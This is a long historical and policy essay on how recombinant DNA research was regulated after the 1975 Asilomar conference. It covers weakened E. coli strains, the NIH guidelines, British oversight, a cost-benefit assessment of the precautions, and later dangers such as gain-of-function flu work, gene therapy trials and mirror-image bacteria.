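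### A weaker bacterium

The rules created a need for bacteria that hardly anyone had tried to make. A biologist could not do a shotgun experiment with bird or mammal DNA until someone had produced an EK2 system and NIH had certified it. In May 1975 the RAC reviewed plans for NIH contracts to build and test suitable microbes.

A month after Berg's 1974 letter, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum on the dangers of *E. coli*, arguing for tighter restrictions and promising to stop some of his own experiments. He now set out to disable the K-12 strain. The guidelines suggested giving bacteria unusual nutritional needs or making them sensitive to bile salts, which are present in the gut. Curtiss's strain, χ1776, had both weaknesses. It could not build a sound cell wall without a chemical that laboratory workers had to supply.

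By January 1977 NIH had certified χ1776 for use with either of two plasmids, and had also certified one weakened virus that infects bacteria. This safety research had a definite practical use, like the AEC's test reactors in Idaho. But NIH would not allow certain experiments until the safety work was done, whereas electricity companies ordered dozens of large reactors while LOFT was still unfinished.

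### Committees and grant money

The RAC drafted and revised the guidelines and advised NIH's director on which weakened systems to certify. Singer lists fourteen members besides the secretary, nearly all scientists or doctors. They included Szybalski, who had voted against the Asilomar statement. Curtiss was also a member, although the committee assessed systems like his.

The scientist in charge of each laboratory made most routine decisions and had to estimate an experiment's hazards, choose the precautions, train the staff and report accidents and serious illnesses. Each university needed a biohazard committee, the forerunner of today's biosafety committees, to certify that the equipment met the required level. NIH's grant reviewers then examined the scientist's judgment along with the rest of the application, and could refer disputes they could not settle to the RAC.

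NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone, but biologists depended heavily on public money, and NIH could make the guidelines a condition of its grants. The original guidelines applied only to research that NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), but a committee of federal agencies later agreed to apply them to everyone the agencies funded. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other agencies had adopted them.

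A company spending its own money could ignore the NIH guidelines, at least until the government made compliance a condition for approving new drugs. NIH also had too few staff to inspect laboratories, so it relied on universities, which had an interest in keeping their grants. Like the AEC, NIH promoted the work it was supposed to control. But NIH could probably refuse a project more easily, because it would be stopping one experiment, while the AEC would have been abandoning a half-built power station on the shore of Lake Erie.

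### Cambridge takes a vote

Scientists had written the guidelines with limited public involvement, and some members of the public wanted more say. In an open letter to the Asilomar conference, Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, had argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public could take part. Conference participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

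The best-known local dispute began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1976, when Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory. The city asked researchers to suspend the more hazardous experiments while it considered the matter. A review board of seven citizens, a doctor and the city's health commissioner then held extensive public hearings. In 1977 the city allowed the research under an ordinance that added to the NIH containment rules and required public health monitoring.

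In Cambridge, ordinary citizens heard the evidence and accepted most of what NIH had already proposed, although many biologists had feared that a public debate would end in a ban. Other cities that passed their own laws mostly did the same. The Cambridge ordinance also applied to laboratories that received no federal money, which the NIH Guidelines could not cover.

### Britain's different path

Britain's rules owed more to a past laboratory accident. In March 1973 a technician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine caught smallpox. Doctors at first suspected meningitis or glandular fever and put her on an open hospital ward, where she infected two visitors, who died. Huzair argues that this and other laboratory accidents led British officials to treat genetic research mainly as a workers' safety issue. A 1974 law on health and safety at work covered universities as well as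 factories, so Britain already had a legal basis for regulation.

After Berg's letter, a group of senior scientists under the botanist Lord Ashby studied the new techniques. They reported in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, that the hazards seemed less serious than some members had first thought and that work should continue with precautions. A second group, led by the bacteriologist Robert Williams, recommended four levels of containment in August 1976. Its members preferred to judge each experiment separately and let more specific rules develop from experience. Singer notes that, unlike NIH, they did not prohibit any type of experiment.

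Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group began reviewing proposals in December 1976. It had eight scientific and medical experts, four people representing the public, four from trade unions, two from industry and one from university management. The union seats gave laboratory workers, who would be exposed first if something escaped, more representation than they had on the American Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The group gained full legal status in 1978.

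Britain's group had a wider membership than the RAC but was less open. The Official Secrets Act bound its members until 1978, and one British professor compared its decisions with those of a papal enclave. The RAC announced its meetings, and journalists attended them. Its members also wrote detailed rules in advance, so an American biologist could look up the precautions for working with a chicken gene, while a British one had to submit a proposal and wait for advice.

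### Did scientists want to avoid legislation?

Critics have argued that biologists regulated themselves partly to stop politicians from doing it. Accounts of Asilomar provide good evidence for this. Baltimore opened the conference by warning that if the participants could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Some participants expected governments to ban the research unless scientists took the hazards seriously. Fredrickson, a sympathetic historian of the conference, writes that the lawyers' talks on the last evening made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

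The organisers gave a different reason. In the *Summary Statement*, they wrote that ignorance of the hazards had "compelled us to conclude" that considerable caution was wise. Brenner also told the conference that it would have failed if anyone thought its purpose was to settle what happened in America the following week. Earlier events partly support them. Berg postponed his experiment in 1971, when the dispute was still private, and several signatories of the 1974 letter were delaying their own research. Fear of legislation explains the rush to agree on the last morning much better than it explains the original pause.

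A selfish motive may have affected who took part, though it would not make a P3 laboratory less safe, and people can worry about a hazard and about regulation at the same time. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian whose criticisms Fredrickson summarises, suggested that the organisers could have asked health organisations to nominate experts on infectious disease and invited environmental and workplace safety groups. He admitted that a more open meeting might have lost control of the issues.

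In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate recombinant DNA. None passed, partly because the politicians disagreed and partly because scientists lobbied to leave oversight to NIH.

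## Were the recombinant DNA precautions worth their cost?

In June 1977, while Congress was considering its bills, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain that carried most of the foreign DNA, could ever cause an epidemic. Participants at the Asilomar conference had discussed this question only briefly.

### Could K-12 become dangerous?

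To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to survive the stomach, attach to the intestine, compete with the bacteria already there, harm its host and spread to other people. These abilities depend on many genes, and K-12 had lost some of them over about fifty years in laboratories. The participants at Falmouth reviewed studies in which K-12 had failed to settle in the guts of volunteers who swallowed it. Researchers had also given K-12 genes that help other strains cause disease, without producing a dangerous bacterium. The participants concluded that adding foreign DNA would not enable K-12 to cause an epidemic.

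Some of this reasoning was available at Asilomar. Fredrickson writes that one working group's report included similar calculations, but the debate moved too fast for people to think about them properly. Two British bacteriologists also presented evidence at the meeting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

The Falmouth conclusion covered only the risk that the K-12 strain of E. coli would cause an epidemic. A laboratory worker could still fall ill, and researchers had hardly tested whether K-12 could pass foreign DNA to the most common gut bacteria.

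### A tumour virus in mice

Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested one of the feared experiments directly. They put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can give them tumours, into *E. coli* to see whether the bacteria could then infect mice with the virus. Infection would have made Robert Pollack's 1971 warning about Paul Berg's SV40 experiment look much more serious.

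The researchers fed the bacteria to some mice and injected others with them. In results published in 1979, bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA in a plasmid infected none of the mice. The DNA became infectious again once the researchers cut it out of the plasmid, so it still worked. When they used a different carrier and joined two copies of the viral DNA end to end, injections infected some mice, though much less efficiently than the virus itself.

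A European test had a similar result. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists, tried several combinations of polyoma and carrier DNA on mouse cells (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). None was as infectious as polyoma DNA alone, and most were much less so.

Critics pointed to the infections in the American experiment as a sign that some danger remained. But biologists already worked with the whole polyoma virus, so that was the useful comparison, and the viral DNA was safer in bacteria than in the virus. The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of DNA, since a gene for a bacterial toxin, for example, might work well in *E. coli*.

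### How NIH loosened the rules

By the time the American polyoma results appeared, NIH had already begun to relax its guidelines.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1977 | EMBO's advisory committee calls for much weaker containment, especially for work with K-12 |
| January 1978 | Virologists meeting at Ascot, England, conclude that copying viral DNA in bacteria is no riskier than handling the virus |
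| December 1978 | NIH releases revised guidelines that greatly reduce containment for K-12 |
| January 1980 | NIH puts nearly all experiments at the lowest level |

The 1978 revision also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, which reversed the approach of 1975.

International competition added to the pressure to relax the rules. French officials had approved an experiment with DNA from a human virus in a P3 laboratory, while the same experiment in the United States would have required P4, the highest containment level. EMBO's executive secretary, John Tooze, raised the difference at an NIH hearing in December 1977, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were doing work still barred in the United States. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that EMBO had planned its polyoma test partly to get restrictions reduced. The evidence was still good,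 but many of the people interpreting it wanted to do the restricted experiments.

At least one member of the RAC, NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA, opposed the 1980 change. Tests had shown that some weakened strains survived in people better than expected, and the member thought NIH was moving ahead of its own research on the risks.

According to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history in the magazine Distillations, NIH made the guidelines non-mandatory in 1981 and then relaxed them almost entirely. The claim that they became non-mandatory seems to be wrong, since Grace quotes a 2010 account that still describes compliance as a condition of NIH funding. NIH removed most restrictions on ordinary experiments but kept the system that enforced the rest.

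### Grace's evaluation

Grace wrote her 2015 evaluation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from artificial intelligence. She wanted to know whether Asilomar was a real precedent for scientists acting early against an unfamiliar danger. She interviewed Berg, his fellow organiser David Baltimore and the Harvard geneticist George Church. MIRI cautioned that nobody had independently checked her conclusions.

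She found that the scientists achieved most of their immediate aims, including a moratorium that everyone observed. Even companies followed the guidelines, although nobody could force them to. Berg told her that companies were stricter than most universities, because a firm that ignored the rules risked having angry neighbours close it down. Her findings rely partly on the organisers' own recollections, so they may be a little generous.

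But the accidental dangers were close to non-existent. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. If even one experiment in a million had caused an outbreak, there would have been hundreds of outbreaks. The precautions cannot explain this record, because researchers did most of those experiments after NIH had relaxed the rules. The record does not show that every possible combination of genes is safe, and Grace treats deliberate misuse as a separate matter.

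The weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed when they expected them to starve outside the laboratory. Church told Grace that wild *E. coli* make the nutrients these strains lacked and release them when they break open. When he and his colleagues tested this by mixing weakened strains with broken wild bacteria, the weakened strains survived. Wild and laboratory *E. coli* tend to end up in the same places, such as sewers, so escaped bacteria could survive in the same way.

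Ordinary K-12 may be too weak to survive in the environment anyway. *Environmental assessment of recombinant DNA fermentations*, a summary of papers from a 1992 industry meeting, reports that five companies tested K-12 strains in simulated natural environments and none survived. The companies used these bacteria in manufacturing or planned to, so they had a stake in the result. Their results and Church's are compatible if survival depends on what else is present.

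### If the danger had been real

Grace also asks whether the same precautions would have prevented a disaster if recombinant DNA had been as dangerous as some people feared. She thinks they would have helped somewhat, but how much depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. The precautions prevent half of the harm if each escape gives people a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape destroys civilisation, they only delay that destruction by about a month.

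She then imagines that the experiments had looked more dangerous from the start. The scientists could have moved many of them to higher containment levels, and they had already agreed to postpone a few. But they had no precautions beyond the highest level, and it is unclear whether they would have stopped a large part of their field over a danger they could not prove. Many wanted to continue their research and keep control of it, and a significant minority believed that nobody should ever restrict science.

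Researchers also tended to judge their own experiments too kindly. Berg, Maxine Singer and James Watson all noticed that researchers saw risks in other people's work but not in their own. Pollack said he was free to worry because he did not need the technique. He thought that if he had been using it, he would probably have explained his worries away.

### A few years ahead, not fifteen

After talking to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Grace chose six features that make early safety work look unlikely to succeed. She then checked how many applied to Asilomar.

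| Feature | Did it apply to Asilomar? |
|---|---|
| The danger is unlike earlier ones | Partly. The organisms were new, but mutants and species moved between continents posed similar problems. |
| Few leading scientists are worried | No. Some of the most respected people in the field led the effort. |
| The danger is complicated to predict | Yes. It involved virology, bacteriology and the spread of disease. |
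| The solution is useful only against that danger | Mostly. Better laboratory safety was the main exception. |
| There is little feedback on whether the work is helping | Mostly. Nobody could recall an escaped organism, and experimenting with escapes was too risky. |
| Work starts at least fifteen years before the danger | No. The experiments were already possible or about to begin. |

The finding on feedback may be slightly too pessimistic, since biologists could quickly test weakened bacteria against NIH's standard. But Church's experiment supports Grace's caution, because the bacteria could pass that test and still survive in conditions the test did not include.

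The last finding matters most for judging early investment. Baltimore told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away, because they had enough to do with what was already possible. He had not expected the new methods, and he knew of nobody who had predicted them. Berg remembered discussing gene therapy and better crops, but as distant benefits. The participants did mention the risks of producing altered bacteria on an industrial scale, but even industrial production was not far off, since clinical trials of human insulin made by bacteria began in 1980.

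Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can organise quickly once a danger seems close, but nobody involved tried to start fifteen or more years ahead, so it offers little support for doing that. Grace found no earlier research aimed at the dangers of recombinant DNA, although existing debates about genetic engineering and scientists' responsibilities had made people more willing to listen.

### What the caution cost

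Some of the delay began before any rules existed. Janet Mertz, the graduate student in Berg's laboratory whose project had alarmed Pollack, had made good progress by June 1971. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, she had isolated a suitable plasmid and shown that she could put it back into *E. coli*. She then gave up the experiment. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen reported copying joined DNA in bacteria two years later, so Pollack's objection may have delayed that step by a year or more.

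The moratorium was short, but the strict guidelines stayed in force for two and a half years. Watson recalled a delay of about two years, during which he "just thought about regulations, not about science". Baltimore put aside polio research that would have used the new technique. But the rules did not stop recombinant DNA research. By early 1978 researchers had completed more than 250 studies, and two years later NIH was funding over 1,000 projects.

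Institutions also paid for buildings they turned out not to need. In 1975 the new European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg approved a special containment building. Construction and furniture were expected to cost about 5 million German marks, or $2 million, and running the building another $1 million. It was ready in November 1977, a year before NIH relaxed its rules. By November 1980 nobody had asked to use it for P4 work. The money was not entirely wasted, because scientists used the building for less hazardous experiments, and by 1981 it was probably the most crowded part of the laboratory.

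The public controversy took up a great deal of scientists' time. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, talked about Frankenstein. One congressman proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison for breaking the guidelines, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Berg travelled around the country speaking to councils and universities, and told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, admitted in a letter that he had been too optimistic about limiting the damage to science from this "hurricane of political action".

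The experience may also have discouraged later warnings. Grace quotes a National Science Foundation official as saying that many scientists were so bitter that they swore never to take such an open position again. Another recalled Singer saying that she would not touch a public policy issue for 100 years. If scientists learn that they will lose several years of research by raising a concern, some will stay quiet next time.

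### What it bought

The clearest benefit was safer laboratories. Many who took up the new technique were biochemists who had never handled dangerous microbes. Berg told Grace that experienced microbiologists were appalled to see students pouring gallons of bacterial culture down the drain. The guidelines forced these researchers to learn better habits. Church thinks the attention to physical containment also helped people who worked with natural pathogens, which he considers more dangerous than the recombinant versions.

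Asilomar deserves only part of the credit for this. The 1973 meeting on tumour viruses had recommended some of the same habits but could not impose them, and NIH had a committee on biological hazards by 1972. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, credit the debate with measures that let people use the technology safely. Pollack is not a neutral judge, because he helped to start that debate.

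The organisers also believe their openness won public trust. Baltimore told Distillations that things "would have been a lot worse" if they had not acted as they did. That is plausible, since a cover-up would have looked terrible, but their openness also brought the issue to the attention of the mayor of Cambridge.

Whether avoiding federal legislation was a benefit depends on how good the legislation would have been. The guidelines were at least easy to revise, whereas a licensing commission set up by law would probably have been harder to dismantle in 1980.

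### Should they have known better?

Berg told Grace that many of his colleagues now think the scientists of 1975 should have known better. Some people said so at the time. In September 1974 Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, wrote to Berg that bacteria pick up foreign DNA in nature all the time, including in the human gut, and that any combinations with an advantage would already be common. Davis concluded that new combinations made in a laboratory would not spread, so only the people working with them were at risk. Biologists also knew from long experience that mutant microbes are usually weak.

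His argument was good but not conclusive. Biologists were planning to combine tumour viruses and bacteria far more often than was likely to happen in nature, and to grow the results in huge numbers. An organism can also do harm before competitors displace it, and a gene for antibiotic resistance gives bacteria an advantage in a patient taking that antibiotic.

Twenty-five years after the conference, Berg thought the scientists had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be cautious because they had no data. Some of the most reassuring facts emerged only after the conference. In 1977, for example, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random piece of animal DNA is unlikely to make a working protein in *E. coli*. Fredrickson argues against judging the conference by the later absence of accidents or by the benefits of the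 research. Grace leaves the question open, noting that today's scientists know more biology than those of 1975 but do not necessarily reason better about uncertain risks.

The case for caution was stronger in 1974 than in 1977. A short pause was reasonable while people gathered what they knew. But if the organisers had invited more experts on infectious disease, as Krimsky later suggested, the conference might have reached the Falmouth conclusion two years earlier. After Falmouth, NIH took another eighteen months to relax the rules, which is harder to defend than the moratorium.

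### When a false alarm is worth acting on

A precaution can be right even if the danger proves unreal, because people have to choose before they know. The expected benefit of a precaution is:

B = p × r × L

where *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *r* is the share of the harm that the precaution would prevent, and *L* is the size of the harm. The precaution is worth taking if *B* is greater than its cost.

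Suppose the rules cost $40 million, and a real danger would do $20 billion of harm. These figures are invented, but they show how the decision changes:

| Chance the danger is real | Share of harm prevented | Expected benefit | Worth $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | One half | $100 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | One tenth | $20 million | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | One half | $1 million | No |

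In the first row, the rules are a good decision even though there is a 99% chance they will prevent nothing. The second row shows why it matters whether weakened bacteria really are weak. The third shows why NIH was right to loosen the rules once the evidence had reduced the estimated risk.

The calculation also shows when caution goes too far. Mertz later said she abandoned her experiment because she did not want to create something that killed a million people, even if the chance was only 1 in 10³⁰. Taken literally, that is an expected loss of 10⁻²⁴ lives, far too small to justify giving up any useful research. Watson took the opposite extreme in 1979, when he wrote that he would not spend a penny finding out whether recombinant DNA could create new diseases. That position makes sense only if the chance was already known to be tiny.

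Berg told Grace that the members of his 1974 committee thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that none could say the risk was zero. A 1 in 100 chance of harm and a 1 in 10³⁰ chance both fit that description, but only the first could justify a seven-month pause.

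## Did the recombinant DNA institutions cope with later dangers?

When NIH relaxed its rules at the end of the 1970s, it kept the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), the local biosafety committees and the safety conditions attached to grants. Biologists had designed all three to prevent laboratory accidents. The Asilomar organisers had left weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, and participants said little about factories or releasing altered organisms outdoors. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends" (quoted by GMWatch, 2025, a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops).

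The narrow agenda probably made it possible to agree in four days, but governments later had to handle the subjects it left out with whatever institutions they had.

### A weapons programme behind a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union had signed it in 1972, but its leaders were expanding a secret weapons programme in which tens of thousands of people eventually worked. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, ran much of the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent molecular biologist, was one of its promoters and persuaded the leadership that the new genetics had military uses.

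One of the programme's aims was to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the kind of work that Paul Berg's 1974 letter had asked scientists to put off. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

The NIH Guidelines could not have prevented any of this, because they bound only people who wanted American grants. The treaty covered the Soviet Union but had no inspection system. Grace's finding that everyone observed the 1974 moratorium is therefore evidence about scientists who worked in the open, not about a government that wanted the dangerous result and could hide the work.

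### Factories and fields

NIH had written its containment levels for work at a laboratory bench, but a company making insulin in bacteria needed tanks holding thousands of litres. In 1980 NIH published separate recommendations for large-scale work. Many companies voluntarily sent their plans to the RAC. The committee held closed sessions to protect trade secrets, which reduced its openness, one of its main strengths. NIH had also chosen its members mostly for their knowledge of biology and medicine, not of factory equipment.

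The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, set a more lasting standard in 1986 with safety principles called Good Industrial Large-Scale Practice. A factory could use much the same precautions for an altered organism as for the unaltered one if the host had a long record of safe use and the added DNA was harmless. This followed Asilomar's principle of matching precautions to risk, but it came four years after American regulators approved insulin made by bacteria. The delay did little harm because the organisms were weak and NIH's interim advice already existed.

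The institutions had more trouble with outdoor releases. The 1976 guidelines prohibited them, but in 1983 NIH approved a University of California plan to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. The activist Jeremy Rifkin and several organisations sued. A federal judge stopped the test in 1984 because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects, and an appeals court upheld that order in 1985.

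The RAC had approved a kind of experiment that it lacked the ecological expertise to judge. In 1986 the White House divided responsibility among agencies with legal powers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would handle drugs and food, the Department of Agriculture crops, and the Environmental Protection Agency many of the microbes. The first authorised sprayings took place in April 1987. The frost bacteria caused no known harm, so the RAC's mistake mainly delayed the researchers.

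### Gene therapy in public

The RAC did better with gene therapy, which tries to treat disease by giving patients new genetic material. The wording of its rules gave it authority, since putting recombinant DNA into a person was still an experiment with recombinant DNA.

NIH had already shown that it could punish a researcher who ignored those rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH withdrew some of his funding. In 1985 the RAC published a list of questions for anyone proposing gene therapy, covering safety, the choice of patients and informed consent. Its members then discussed the proposals in public. Doctors gave the first authorised treatment in September 1990, to a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency.

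By the mid-1990s the FDA was also reviewing every trial. It had the legal power to stop one, but did most of its work confidentially. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, thought the double review was wasteful and proposed abolishing the RAC. After objections he kept it as a forum for discussing unusual proposals, but in 1997 he ended its power to approve trials.

Two years later, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a partly controlled liver disorder, joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He died on 17 September 1999, four days after researchers gave him a modified virus carrying a gene. The FDA found that the researchers had treated him while his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit and had not promptly reported side effects in earlier volunteers.

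When the RAC reviewed the trial in 1995, some members objected to delivering the virus straight to the liver, and the researchers agreed to use another route. The FDA later had them return to the original plan, and nobody told the RAC. The committee had raised a relevant concern and then lost track of it, though it is unclear whether the other route would have saved Gelsinger.

NIH then asked researchers who used the same type of virus for any reports they had failed to send. The researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious medical events to NIH, or less than 6%. The patients' own illnesses probably caused many of these events, but the RAC relied on researchers to report problems and had not heard about most of them. In response, NIH tightened its reporting rules and required researchers to finish the RAC's review before enrolling patients in a trial.

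The RAC's work shrank again as gene therapy became more familiar. In August 2018, NIH proposed to remove the committee from its guidelines and limit the guidelines to biosafety (NIH, 2018). It ended the review of individual trials the following April, arguing that other kinds of clinical research were not subject to the same overlapping oversight by NIH and the FDA (NIH, 2019). A new advisory committee on emerging technologies replaced the RAC but did not routinely review trials.

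NIH's reasoning was sound for ordinary trials, since a second review can delay treatment without making it safer. But ending that review made oversight less open. A patient's family could attend a RAC meeting and hear experts disagree about a trial, whereas the FDA's discussions with a company are mostly private.

### When the experiment itself is the danger

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The researchers wanted to learn whether H5N1 could start a pandemic, but critics feared that the modified viruses might cause one if they escaped or if someone copied the work.

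The recombinant DNA rules were a poor fit for this dispute. A local biosafety committee could judge whether a laboratory was secure enough, but its main job was not to decide whether an experiment was worth doing or whether a journal should print the results. A separate federal panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), could consider publication, but it saw the papers only after the work was finished. In December 2011 it asked the journals to leave out important details. The following March it reversed its position after seeing revised versions, voting 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's paper.

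Researchers on the virus also agreed to stop work for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. They resumed in January 2013, and the US government issued new rules a month later, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The old guidelines were of some use, because NIH added to them special requirements for containment, training and health monitoring in work with the most dangerous flu viruses.

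In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories had several accidents with anthrax and flu samples. That October the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza or the viruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous. The pause lasted three years and affected about 20 projects, some of which NIH later exempted.

That year, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing such work had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have between a 1% and about a 10% chance of starting one. Fouchier thought the true risk was far lower because his laboratory had extra safeguards. As with early reactors, there were too few relevant accidents to settle the argument, and nobody could test the answer safely.

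### Four policies in nine years

Between 2017 and 2026, the US government published three policies on this research and issued one executive order that overturned the second of them.

| Policy | What it covers | Who reviews the work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Work expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous | A health department panel, if the funding agency refers the project |
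| May 2024 | More pathogens and more kinds of experiment | The institution first, then the funding agency |
| July 2026 | Any biological agent, if the work could have one of seven outcomes and do serious harm | One federal board for uncertain cases, with a funding ban on the rest |

The 2017 policy depended on officials recognising a dangerous project and sending it to the panel. They referred only a few projects in the first five years. NIH did not refer its grant for bat coronavirus research in Wuhan, China, because it judged the work to be outside the definition. After the Covid-19 pandemic began in that city, many people no longer trusted such judgments, although the origin of the pandemic is still disputed. In February 2022 the government asked the NSABB to assess the existing rules (NSABB, 2023).

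The 2024 policy brought more studies under review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have covered, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). It did not directly regulate private research, but Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that it directed institutions with any federal life-science funding to apply similar oversight to their privately funded work. COGR, an association of research universities, complained of "substantial new burdens" on scientists and administrators.

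The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous work of this kind and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed with no replacement by mid-September. The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

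The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that is likely to make a pathogen more harmful, help it spread or weaken immunity against it, among other outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. Scientists must state in writing whether their project might fall under the ban. A single review board considers the uncertain cases, and it can audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists reported no such risk. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

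The audits address a real weakness, since researchers tend to judge their own experiments too kindly. The new board is also separate from the agencies that award grants. But the definition of serious harm is very broad, and a footnote says that medical benefits should be weighed against it, which is hard to reconcile with a complete ban. Lipsitch, who wanted stricter controls, said the possible results ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

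A penalty of five years without funding may also deter scientists from safe work that looks similar. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology thinks the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society's strategy chief said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in facilities and training instead. That would reduce accidents, but it would not address the view that some of these viruses shouldn't exist at all.

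The suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review board. One part of the policy sets a 120-day deadline for the guidance, which passed in mid-November 2026, and another sets a 180-day deadline, which would fall in mid-January 2027.

The government enforces the policy mainly through grants, as NIH did in 1976. According to the policy itself, only a new law could stop all such research in the United States.

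### Rewriting the 1976 guidelines

NIH kept adapting its original rules during this dispute. NIH (2024) added requirements for laboratory work on gene drives, genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. Nobody at Asilomar had discussed gene drives, but local committees already existed to check containment.

The guidelines still covered only recombinant and synthetic genetic material, so a harmless bacterium with an added gene could need a committee's approval while a dangerous natural microbe did not, though other rules might apply to it. In March 2026, an association of biosafety professionals asked NIH to cover natural pathogens and toxins as well (ABSA International, 2026).

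In August NIH proposed to replace the guidelines with a policy on all biological hazards to human health. The draft, published as NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would keep the local committees and require them to post their minutes online. It would also create a national centre to analyse accidents and near misses, like the one the nuclear industry got after Three Mile Island. A single committee member could approve some low-risk experiments, and the policy would no longer cover work on genetically modified plants, according to a comparison by NIH (2026).

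The proposal would base oversight on the harm an organism can do rather than on a technique. That makes sense, given that the technique turned out to be safe. The local committees seem to be the most durable product of the 1970s rules, since NIH wants to give them more work fifty years later.

### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had made. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Known life mainly uses one form of each, such as right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

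Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. The scientists feared that a mirror bacterium could evade them all, cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment. Some of the scientists had worked towards creating mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

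This effort began at a much earlier stage of the technology than Asilomar did. Biologists could already join DNA in 1975, whereas Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, writes that mirror life may be ten to 30 years away. Nobody is known to be trying to make it now, though the European Union, the United States and China funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019 (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Scientists can therefore give it up without abandoning a technique their careers depend on.

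NIH's approach of starting with strict rules and relaxing them later may not work for mirror life. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want governments to act before then, because they expect few reliable warning signs.

Mirror bacteria might be too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which would make them another false alarm. But a ban on making the complete organism currently has very little downside.

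The harm to research would grow if governments also restricted the steps that lead to mirror life. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs because they last longer in the body, and the 2024 paper supported continuing that research. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Stopping there would leave a wider safety margin but might block useful work. At a 2026 panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to that science diplomacy foundation, argued for a few narrow limits instead of a sweeping global agreement.

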